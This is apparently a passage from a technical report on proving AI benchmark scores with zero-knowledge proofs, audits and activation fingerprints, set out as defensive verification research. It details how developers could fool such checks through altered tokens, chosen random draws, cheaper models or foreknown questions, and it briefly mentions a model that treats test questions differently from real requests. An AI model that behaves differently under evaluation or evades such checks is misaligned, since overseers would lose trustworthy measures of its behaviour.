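*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) presented zk-SNARKs for MobileNet v2 on ImageNet, a much harder image test, using networks of different sizes and images of different resolutions. One version had the right label among its top five predictions 79% of the time, and its proof took 10 seconds to check. A smaller version's proof took only 0.7 seconds, but its accuracy by the same measure was 59%. A developer that shrinks its model to make the proof practical has proved the score of the smaller model, which may not be the one it sells.

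### A general tool for proving scores

These systems were mostly built around one type of model. South and colleagues, some of whom work for the company EZKL, used the company's open-source toolkit to handle any model saved in ONNX, a common file format.

In their procedure, the toolkit first converts the model into a circuit and produces a large *proving key* and a small *verification key*. The developer runs the model on the test as usual and saves the inputs and outputs. It then makes a proof for each input-output pair, with the weights as a secret input and a hash of the weights in the public result. Finally, it packages the proofs and publishes them with the score. The table shows the resources needed for one proof for several of the models they tried.

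| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
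| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Proving the simple network's answers to all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, would take about 50 minutes. For nanoGPT, the small language model, each proof covers one token and takes 46 minutes, so proving 500 one-letter answers would take 16 days on one machine. A developer could run the whole model first and then prove the steps in parallel, but every machine would need enough memory for the 219 GB key.

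Proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of parameters. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but does a quarter of the arithmetic, and its proof takes a twentieth of the time. The toolkit also rounds the size of each calculation up to a power of two. NanoGPT has 9.4 million constraints, just over 2^23 (8.4 million), so it needs proof parameters sized for 16.8 million. A model with about 11% fewer constraints would have fitted into half the space.

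Specialised methods can be far more efficient. *zkCNN* produced a proof for a network with 60 times as many parameters as nanoGPT in about a thirtieth of the time, although the two teams used different computers and types of model. Full-sized language models need their own proof methods.

When the developer sets the toolkit to save resources, rounding can change the model's outputs by a few percent. The benchmark score won't necessarily fall by the same amount, because a small change affects an answer only when the top options are nearly tied. If option C scores 31 and the runner-up scores 18, the answer stays the same. The developer can measure the rounded model's benchmark score before generating any proofs. It can also try several rounding settings and keep the one that happens to score best, so it should commit to the settings along with the weights.

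### What the published proofs reveal

The developer can publish the proofs as a simple bundle, and readers then calculate the score themselves. The bundle shows every answer the model gave, so readers can look for problems the developer didn't mention, such as a face-recognition model that does well overall but badly on darker-skinned faces. Competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model.

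The alternative is another circuit that checks all the individual proofs and outputs only the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to review the code that calculates the accuracy. A secret test needs this circuit because publishing the bundle of individual proofs would reveal the questions.

Neither option hides the model's design. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal the general architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, write that existing schemes for convolutional networks disclose the number and order of the layers and the size of their filters, and they aim to hide the architecture as well as the weights. Developers of proprietary language models often keep both secret, so they would probably want the same.

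Once the model is on sale, a customer who gets a suspicious answer can use the hash of the weights to challenge the developer to prove that the tested model could have produced it. The developer only has to save a small record when it gives the answer, and can make the proof later if challenged. South and colleagues note that the proof shows the tested model can produce that answer, not that it was the model running at the time. A developer that serves a cheaper model could pass whenever both models give the same answer, so the challenges need to cover many different inputs.

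*Beyond Training* (2026) calls the work of South and colleagues "foundational", but finds that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs as a product.

### Who can compute the proof

The developer is the obvious prover because it has the model's weights. It also needs the test questions to compute the model's answers, so a proof it produces can hide the test from the public but not from the developer itself.

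This doesn't matter if the test is no longer secret. At the end of a commit-and-reveal schedule, readers can check everything except whether the committed model wrote the answers. To let them check that too, the developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the weights behind C_w answer 410 of the opened questions correctly. The proof must use the same settings as the original run, including any random choices, and even then rounding might change an answer or two.

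The evaluator can be the prover when the model's weights are public. It downloads the model, runs it in private and publishes a proof that keeps the questions and answer key secret. Readers can check that the weights in the proved statement match the public files. They then know that this model earned this score on the test committed to in C_T, under the agreed grading, and the developer never sees a question. Readers still need a record of the evaluator's commitments, because it could have run several secret tests and published only one result.

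Readers learn little from a proved score alone if nobody can inspect the test. South and colleagues suggest two ways to make the score more informative. The evaluator can use the same committed test for several models, so that readers can at least compare them, and can prove separate facts about the test, such as how many questions it has on each subject. Opening a random sample of questions would also help.

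A third party that has both the weights and the questions could also generate the proof. The evaluator and developer would have to trust that party to keep their secrets, but neither they nor the readers would have to trust its calculations.

### When both the model and the test are secret

For a proprietary model and a secret test, a zero-knowledge proof has to be combined with a method that lets someone run the model without seeing both the model and the test. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier schemes for convolutional networks and finds that most protect only the model or only the test data. *zkCNN* and vCNN keep the model secret, while ZEN keeps the test data secret but shares the model's parameters with the verifier. One earlier scheme protects both, but only a verifier chosen in advance can check its proofs.

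The pvCNN design adds homomorphic encryption. Encrypting the whole calculation would make it 10,000 to 100,000 times slower, so Weng and colleagues split the network in two.

1. The evaluator commits to its test images, encrypts them and posts the encrypted files. The correct labels are public.
2. The developer commits to both parts of its network. It keeps the first few layers and sends the rest to an outside server.
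3. The developer runs its layers on the encrypted images and proves that it did so correctly.
4. The server receives the results in a form that it can decrypt. It runs the remaining layers, compares the predictions with the labels and proves the score.
5. A group of computers combines the proofs, checks them and posts the verdict on a public platform.

Commitments join the two parts. The developer proves that a committed value is the output of the first part, and the server proves that it used the same value as its input. The server and the developer therefore can't fake a score even if they work together. To speed up the proofs, Weng and colleagues treat a batch of convolutions as one multiplication of two large matrices. This made proving large matrix products 13.9 times faster than with a standard method.

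Even with both encryption and proofs, the scheme provides only limited secrecy. The server receives most of the network's layers in readable form and sees the output of the early layers, from which it might be able to reconstruct the images. The developer can train the network to make reconstruction harder, and must replace the activation function in the encrypted part with a simple polynomial. Both steps alter the model, so the score applies to the altered version. If the server passed the intermediate results back to the developer, the developer would have an even better chance of recovering the test, because it knows exactly which layers produced them.

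This compromise would work poorly for a large language model because nearly all the weights are in the layers that would go to the server, and the developer would have to trust the server's operator to keep them secret.

The evaluator and developer could instead compute the proof jointly under secure multi-party computation, with each holding only shares of the weights and questions. Readers could then check the proof. But making a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and secure computation would slow down every step.

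Combining the proof with an enclave is probably more practical. The enclave could run the model, mark the answers and compute the proof on the same protected machine. If someone later stole an attestation key, they could forge the enclave's signed record but not the proof, so readers would still have good reason to believe the score. Keeping the questions and weights secret would still depend on the security of the hardware.

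## What proofs cost for language models, and cheaper checks

South and colleagues' toolkit took 46 minutes to prove one token from nanoGPT, which has 250,000 parameters. Provers designed for language models can now produce a proof for a 1,024-token request to a model more than a million times that size in about a minute. Proving still takes far more computation than running the model, so several groups have developed weaker checks that add little computation to an ordinary run.

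### From zkLLM to FlashProve and Sable

zkLLM brought proofs to full-sized language models in 2024. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts its time at under 15 minutes per run for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, concentrated on smaller models, and by Solberg's account proved a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. ZKTorch, from the same year, is a more general tool that breaks a model into standard blocks, proves each block and merges the proofs.

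Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), having built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare so that users could check which model had answered them. The other system, Solberg's Sable, comes from the company MoonMath.ai. University groups have also built provers for narrower purposes. For example, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves the output of reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

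The table gives measurements published in 2026. The zkLLM figures are a new measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| System | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
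|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | – | RTX 3090 | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 | A100 | 41–59 s | 18–21 MB | Under 0.5 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 | A100 | 131 s | – | Under 0.5 s |
| VRMaaS | 1–8 billion | 128–1,024 | GPU | 50–206 s | – | 1.9–5.1 s |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 1,024 | H100, 290 GB of main memory | 59 s | 19 MB | 17 s |
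| FlashProve, batch of 24 | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | H100, 290 GB of main memory | 221–226 s | 19 MB per request | 17 s per request |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000, up to 188 GB of main memory | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000, up to 188 GB of main memory | 398 s | At most 500 MB | At most 56 s |

The *zkLLMPoT* times are sums of separately measured operations, so a complete proof could take longer. Liao and colleagues' proofs don't cover the step that turns text into numbers for the model. Companies produced the FlashProve and Sable figures, but both have released their code, so others can repeat the measurements.

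Other vendors' claims are harder to use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the August launch of Attestable, a start-up with $20 million in funding. Attestable's benchmarks used one H100 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, and the company labels the results alpha. The article also cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core.

FlashProve's proofs keep the model's weights secret, unlike Sable's. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open-weight models. But FlashProve covers less of each answer. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser rule, but it still accepts a reply that the developer has cut short. A developer could use this to end a reply just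 before the model changed its answer.

The FlashProve team used Lean, a proof assistant, to show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. According to Pogorelec, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### Where the time goes

Three of Solberg's timings for Qwen2.5-32B allow a rough breakdown. One sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds, four such sequences together took 253 seconds, and one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds.

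Going from one short sequence to four added about 160 seconds, or 53.5 for each. That leaves 39 seconds of the first 92.5 as a fixed cost, presumably for handling the weights. The four short sequences contain as many tokens as the long one, so the extra 145 seconds for the long one should come from *attention*, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a sequence of n tokens, this gives

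seconds ≈ 39 + 0.0101 n + 0.00000072 n²

At 16,384 tokens, the three terms are 39, 166 and 193 seconds, so attention takes about half the time. This matches Solberg's estimate.

Most of the work in proving attention comes from softmax, not matrix multiplication. A prover can check a large matrix product through a few random combinations of its rows and columns, which takes much less computation than checking every multiplication. But softmax needs a table lookup for every pair of tokens in every part of the attention step. In *zkLLMPoT*, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time, while the linear projections and similar matrix products took only 4 to 6 seconds.

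The intermediate values also take up a lot of space. Solberg's 16,384-token proof covers about 6 × 10^11 numbers, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable processes the model one layer at a time and recalculates values instead of storing them. FlashProve similarly moves the weights through the GPU in segments.

Much of the recent speedup comes from using smaller numbers. zkLLM and zkGPT calculate modulo primes of roughly 255 bits, while Sable uses a 31-bit prime that fits in one machine word. With this smaller prime, a result that is wrong by exactly the prime, about 2.1 billion, looks correct, so Solberg limits every sum to keep it from reaching the prime. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

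The design of FlashProve's test model also reduces the amount of computation to prove. Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the proof covers only those. Batching spreads the fixed overhead over many requests, raising the speed from 17 tokens per second for one request to 111 for a batch of 24.

These faster systems have much larger proofs. zkLLM keeps its proof to 183 kilobytes by using a form of commitment that gives very short proofs but requires slower arithmetic. FlashProve and Sable use hashes instead, and their proofs are 100 to nearly 3,000 times larger.

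Even so, the extra computing time is now practical for some evaluations. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Pogorelec reports FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

### One pass over a finished transcript

Writing 10,000 tokens one at a time takes 10,000 passes through the model, but proving them afterwards doesn't.

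Once the transcript exists, the prover can run the model on all of it in a single pass. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so this pass gives the model's prediction for the next token at every point in the text. The proof then has to show that each token in the transcript is the one the model would have picked there.

Each set of weights therefore enters the proof once instead of 10,000 times. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that the number of tokens has little effect on proving time for short texts. Doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the time for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Secure multi-party computation can't use this shortcut to generate an answer, because no transcript exists until the two parties have produced it together.

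Many models pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The software lays these end to end, so that A covers 0 to 0.1, B covers 0.1 to 0.3, C covers 0.3 to 0.9 and D covers 0.9 to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it, so a draw of 0.45 gives C.

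A proof of such a run also has to cover the random draws. If the developer could choose them, it could pick 0.95 whenever the right answer was D, and the proof that the model chose D would still be valid. This would work on any question where the model gives the right answer a nonzero probability. The random numbers should therefore come from a seed that the developer can't choose, such as one based on a randomness beacon. Sable proves every draw, using a seed taken from a value that the client supplies, while FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

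### The price of proving 500 answers

If each question in the running example is 200 tokens long and each answer is one letter, the whole test comes to about 100,000 tokens. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the total is 5.1 million.

| | One-letter answers | 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, one H100 | At most about 80 minutes | Over its limit of 1,024 tokens |
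| Sable, one RTX PRO 6000 | About 22 minutes | About 30 hours |
| Sable, GPU rental | About $1 | About $75 |

The FlashProve figure is based on a full 1,024-token window for every question, which makes 21 batches. The Sable figures come from the formula above, assuming that the short questions are proved in batches of about 80 and that each long transcript is proved separately in 217 seconds. The prices are based on Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Thirty GPUs could finish the long version in about an hour.

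FlashProve's default setting suits multiple-choice tests because it checks one token, which can be the answer. Its 500 proofs would take up 9.4 gigabytes. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 threads and 21 seconds on one, so checking 24 proofs at once, one per thread, is far faster than checking them one after another. All 500 would then take about seven minutes if the computer had enough memory. The long Sable proofs would probably take up 70 to 250 gigabytes, which few readers would download.

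Both estimates are for models whose size is public. Proofs for a proprietary model with ten times as many active parameters would probably cost about ten times as much. That would still be a small sum for a test that decides whether a company may release the model.

### Whose score is it?

The proved score is for a whole-number copy of the model. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Solberg found that the copy of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong found 84.8–84.9% agreement for their copy of TinyLlama. FlashProve's copy differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

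Benchmark scores change much less than individual tokens. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's copy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the running example, 1.6 points is eight questions. A proved score of 82% is therefore a fair estimate of the original model's score, but it can't reliably distinguish two models that are a point apart.

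The evaluator also can't run the original model first and prove the transcript later, because the copy's top-ranked token would soon differ from the one in the transcript and the proof would fail. The developer has to run the test on the copy from the start, and should commit to that copy.

### Why two computers give different answers

Ordinary software runs models with *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because each sum is rounded, the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

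A GPU adds up thousands of products for each value the model computes. The order of the additions depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. Every later token may then change too.

Repeating a run on exactly the same set-up usually gives the same result. The LessWrong page for *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* includes an author's test of this, which found true randomness only where several parts of the chip race to update the same value. But an evaluator rarely has the developer's exact set-up, so a check needs either exact arithmetic or some tolerance for honest differences. That tolerance must be wide enough to avoid false alarms but narrow enough to detect a slightly different model.

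### Commit and audit

A *commit-and-audit* scheme skips most of the proving. The developer records what the model does as it runs, and an auditor later inspects randomly chosen parts of that record. In the running example, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The developer commits to the model's weights before the test.
2. While the model answers, its software saves the values that pass between layers. It builds a Merkle tree from them and publishes the root with each answer.
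3. After the developer has published every root, the auditor or a randomness beacon picks some answers, tokens and layers.
4. For each one, the developer opens the values that went into the layer and the values that came out.
5. The auditor recalculates the layer from the opened inputs and the committed weights, and compares the result with the opened outputs.

The auditor also has to check that the first values in the chain match the question and that the last ones lead to the published answer. Otherwise, the developer could attach a genuine record of one run to the answer from another.

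Carrone, Kingston and colleagues built CommitLLM, a system of this type for open-weight models. Recording the run added 12–14% to the provider's work. A routine audit of Llama 70B took 1.3 milliseconds per token on a CPU, so auditing all 5.1 million tokens of the long test would take just under two hours. The models they tested use 8-bit whole numbers for their weights and for the values passing between layers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, which should make much of the calculation exactly repeatable, although steps such as softmax may still need a tolerance.

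An auditor can avoid repeating a whole matrix product. Lim and Yong describe a shortcut called Freivalds' method. Say the weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input is (5, 6), and the developer claims that the output is (17, 39). The auditor picks two random numbers, 2 and 3, and combines the outputs:

2 × 17 + 3 × 39 = 151

It combines the rows of the matrix in the same way, which gives (11, 16), and applies them to the input:

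11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151

The totals match. If the developer had claimed (17, 40), the first total would have been 154. The auditor can reuse the combined row for many inputs, as long as the developer doesn't learn the random numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each further check then takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. But the auditor needs the weights to compute the combined row.

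*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check in which the developer opens a path of values through the network and the weights on that path. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the whole run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds. The auditor needs only a commitment to the model, but sees some of the weights in every audit.

### How many checks are enough

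The arithmetic is the same as for opening random questions from a test. If a fraction f of the record is false, k independent checks catch at least one false part with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the developer secretly used a better model for 25 of the 500 answers, so f = 0.05. Checking 20 random answers catches this with probability 0.64, and checking 60 raises it to 0.95.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a part. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts. They always proved the first and last parts, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 21 minutes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory and gave a 4.3-megabyte proof. If only one of those 161 parts is false, the three random checks have a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same falsehood.

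As with audits of a test set, the random choice has to come from outside the developer, who could otherwise retry until it misses the false parts. Lim and Yong measured one attempt on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds. Even if the checks would catch the developer 99.9% of the time, the developer would need only about 1,000 attempts, or 12.5 seconds, to find a choice that misses the false parts.

Spot checks work best against a provider that wants to save money, because a cheaper model leaves errors almost everywhere. A developer that wants a better score needs to falsify much less. It could run the right model and change a single token in the reasoning so that the model reaches the correct answer. Doing this for 25 questions takes 25 false tokens out of 5 million, and 10,000 random token checks would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. For a benchmark, the auditor should therefore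 check every token.

### Fingerprints and token comparisons

Checking every token is practical for someone who has the weights, because one pass covers the whole transcript. Two methods use this pass to test whether the same model generated the text, while allowing for small numerical differences.

*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a fingerprint of the model's internal values, or *activations*, while the model writes. The software records the positions and values of the largest activations and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 40 megabytes for 5 million tokens. A checker later runs the transcript through its own copy of the model and compares the largest activations. The fingerprints match if most of these are in the same positions and have nearly the same values. The allowed difference is based on how much honest runs vary between machines.

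In the team's tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, including across different types of GPU. A developer that knows the method might find changes those tests didn't cover.

The basic form of DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no fingerprint. The checker runs the transcript through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed. At each position, it measures how far the developer's token falls short of the one the copy would have picked. Honest runs differ from the copy only at near-ties, so their average shortfall is tiny. A model with weights rounded to 4 bits differs more often and by more.

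With 300 tokens from each, DiFR could tell such a model from the genuine one with an AUC above 0.999. This means that if the checker picks one honest run and one altered run at random, the altered run looks worse more than 99.9% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the checker sets. A second version, which also compares compressed activations, reached the same AUC with only two tokens.

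These rates apply to changes that affect the whole run. A single false token can be mistaken for an honest near-tie if the model was almost undecided at that point, but it should stand out if the model had given it almost no chance.

### Checks that keep the weights secret

CommitLLM, TOPLOC and DiFR suit open-weight models because the checker needs the weights. For a proprietary model, the developer would have to either trust the checker with the weights or let the checker work inside an enclave.

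Two newer designs keep the weights with the developer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model and to the scores it uses to choose each token, which takes about 1 kilobyte of storage per token. The auditor sends requests like any other customer, then reveals itself and demands proofs for some of the answers. The provider can't behave honestly only for the auditor, because it commits to its answers before it learns who was asking.

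*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves randomly chosen parts of an ordinary floating-point run, so the developer doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model. Each check starts from the values the software recorded and allows only the rounding error that one operation can cause, so errors from earlier layers can't build up. In tests on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations, no honest result fell outside the limits.

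Song's default settings are much too loose for a benchmark, because a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth of the tokens would take 2,073 checks per response instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song also says that the method isn't meant to catch small changes to the output after an otherwise honest run. The fastest version took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The argument that it keeps the weights secret is still incomplete.

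| Method | Allowance for rounding | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | None, because it proves a whole-number copy | Developer |
| CommitLLM | Little for whole-number sums | Developer and auditor |
| TOPLOC | Limit on differences between the largest activations | Developer and checker |
| DiFR | Limit on how far tokens fall short of the copy's choices | Developer and checker |
| Song's method | Maximum rounding error of each operation | Developer |

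A checker for TOPLOC or DiFR also needs the full questions and answers, and DiFR needs the random seed. An evaluator already has the questions, so the weights are the only obstacle. If the developer won't even load them into an enclave, then of the methods here, only a full zero-knowledge proof can rule out a handful of altered tokens, and it must cover every token and every random draw. Sable's proofs cover both but don't hide the weights. FlashProve's do hide them, but they don't check random draws.

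## What a verified score does not show

Suppose the evaluator committed to its 500 questions before the run, the developer committed to its weights, and a valid proof shows that the committed weights answered 410 of the committed questions correctly. This verifies the 82% score only for those weights and those questions. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how the model will do on a customer's questions next month.

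### Questions the developer knew in advance

A developer that sees the questions before committing to its model can prove a high score that is almost no guide to how the model performs outside the test. Luck and colleagues used this method to produce the model that scored over 99% in its audit and under 30% on fresh samples. Their experiments used decision trees that make predictions from census, credit and crime records, but an insurer could use the same method to pass an accuracy audit and then wrongly deny claims.

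The cryptography correctly proved that the committed model gave the right answers to the audit questions, but it proved nothing else. Proving that the developer had followed the agreed training procedure wouldn't have helped, because the manipulation was in the training data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't expose the manipulation either, and the attack still worked when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data. The main results are for decision trees, with only preliminary experiments on neural networks, so the 99% and 30% figures are not estimates for a language model.

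Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying private models and found six at least partly exposed to this kind of manipulation. Three offer no protection against it. The other three, which include zkCNN and the 2020 method for decision trees, leave the timing of the audit unclear but suggest using public datasets, which a developer can study beforehand.

The remedy is to change the order. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh questions independently of that model, and the developer proves its score on those. If the auditor draws n questions, the measured error rate is within δ of the true one, except with probability at most

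2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. Suppose the auditor wants a model that is at least 80% accurate. The auditor can pass any model that scores 78% or more, and be almost certain that a model that passes has a true accuracy of at least 76%. With the running example's 500 questions, the same confidence requires a margin of nearly nine points on each side. The formula is cautious, but even a more exact calculation gives almost six points.

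Luck and colleagues assume an honest auditor, so a reader who trusts neither the auditor nor the developer would want a randomness beacon to help choose the questions. The auditor also needs new questions for each audit, because a developer that has learned a substantial part of one set can prepare for a later audit that reuses it.

A score on fresh questions supports conclusions only about the source of those questions. The brain-tumour model that scored 95% at one hospital and 63% at another would have passed an audit that used fresh cases from the first hospital. A model that can tell test questions from customers' requests could also treat the two differently, and drawing more test questions wouldn't reveal this.

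### Attempts that nobody reports

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer gains from testing many variants even if they are all equally good. Suppose 27 models would each average 82%, and each is tested on its own random draw of 500 questions. The best score will typically be about 85%, and a proof of that score would be valid.

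Chettupalli and Dingari measured a similar effect in their exam for agent skills, and their remedy can be adapted to models. Their registry starts each exam with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, task by task, that the skill helps. If the skill is useless, the stake doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The registry can therefore list every skill whose stake reaches 20 and keep the error rate for a single exam at or below 5%.

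The author of a useless skill can simply submit it again. In the simulation, such a skill passed within five attempts 12.7% of the time and within 20 attempts 42.4% of the time. This is what a constant 2.7% chance per exam would produce:

1 − 0.973^20 ≈ 0.42

Chettupalli and Dingari's rule divides the 5% among all versions of a skill. The k-th attempt gets a share proportional to 1/k^1.6, scaled so that the shares add up to 5% however many attempts there are. A smaller share means the stake has to grow further.

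| Attempt | Chance of error allowed | Stake needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19% | 46 |
| 2 | 0.72% | 139 |
| 3 | 0.38% | 265 |
| 20 | 0.018% | About 5,500 |

With this rule, the useless skill passed within 20 attempts only 2.4% of the time. The rule also means longer exams for honest authors. A typical helpful skill needs about 49 tasks to pass at the flat 5% level and about 14 more under the rule, even on its first attempt. On the author's 20th attempt, it would need roughly another 79. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a developer that keeps submitting new versions of a model until one passes a threshold.

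The rule works only if the registry can link related submissions. It links them by the author's key, the type of task and the similarity of the skills, but an author with a new identity gets a new budget. This is probably a smaller problem for frontier models, because they come from a few well-known companies.

Attempts outside the official system are harder to count. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a program that monitors an experiment and has an independent service sign the record. The service registers every run the program observes, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final record includes how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that K-Veritas can't detect runs made without it.

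Fresh questions are the best solution to this problem because they make most private runs harmless. If the scored questions didn't exist during the private runs, the developer can compare 27 variants on its own tests and submit the best one, as in ordinary product development, and the score is still a fair estimate of that variant's performance.

An exam that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough also tends to overstate the improvement, even with one attempt and complete records, because it is more likely to stop after a lucky stretch. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated such exams and found that skills that truly raised the pass rate by five points appeared to raise it by about eight when they passed. They recommend that the registry first show a lower bound on the improvement, which doesn't have this bias.

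### How much the results give away

An enclave can hide the test questions from the developer, but the developer still sees the results. A single total score reveals very little about the questions, though more detailed results reveal more.

| Published result | Most it can disclose |
|---|---|
| One total out of 500 | 9 bits |
| Ten subject scores, each out of 50 | 57 bits |
| Right or wrong for every question | 500 bits |

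A developer that has logged the questions can work out most of the answer key from a list of marks, but the list is of little use to a developer that has seen neither the questions nor its model's answers.

Small disclosures also add up when an evaluator reuses a test. In a contest where entrants submit answers, an entrant could change the answer to question 137 from A to B and resubmit. If the total falls by one, A was right, and if it rises by one, B was right. If the total stays the same, one more submission shows whether C or D is right. An entrant could recover the whole answer key this way in at most 1,000 extra submissions, even though each one reveals only a total.

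The Ladder, a rule that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning contests, limits what entrants can learn from repeated submissions. The organiser picks a step size, such as one percentage point, and records each entrant's best published score. If a new submission beats that score by more than one step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old score.

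Suppose the record is 82%. Submissions that score 79% or 82.6% both get back "82%", while one that scores 83.8% gets back "84%", which becomes the new record. Changing one answer moves the true score by only 0.2 points, so it usually doesn't change the reported score. An entrant just below the next step could still learn something from a single change, but the score needed to set a new record then rises.

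Exact totals could disclose almost 9,000 bits of information over 1,000 submissions. Under the Ladder, the published score starts at 82% and can only rise in whole points, up to 100%. The number of possible score sequences over the same 1,000 submissions limits disclosure to about 127 bits.

The Ladder also hides real improvements that are smaller than a step. Blum and Hardt's guarantee is weak for small tests. The possible error shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so for 500 questions the guarantee rules out very little. The Ladder doesn't protect against a developer that already has the questions and can work out the answers. It makes most sense for a test that the evaluator runs repeatedly in an enclave or on its own machines. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so it would need to read the previous record from somewhere the developer can't alter, such as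 a transparency log.

### What a commitment can and cannot fix in advance

An evaluator can put much more than questions and answers into its commitment. Some of what determines a score's meaning still stays outside.

| Part of the evaluation | Can go into a commitment | Stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Text, answer key, statement of what the test measures | Whether the test measures it |
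| Model used as a judge | Prompt, settings, pass mark, and weights if the evaluator has them | Whether its verdicts are right |
| Agent test | Tasks, tools, time limit, saved web pages, rule for failed runs | Live websites |
| Model in use | Weights, system prompt, settings | Later updates and what customers ask |

**Bad questions.** A hash locks in a test's questions whether or not they are well chosen. Opening a random sample can reveal wrong labels, but a test with 500 correct labels can still measure the wrong skill. Truong and colleagues give the example of a "general intelligence" benchmark that mostly tests programming or recall of facts.

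They recommend keeping a test's content private while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups. An evaluator could publish similar documents and include them in its commitment, so that it can't redefine the test after seeing the scores. The evidence will be harder to get for new AI tests, because they lack anything like the SAT's long record of students' later grades.

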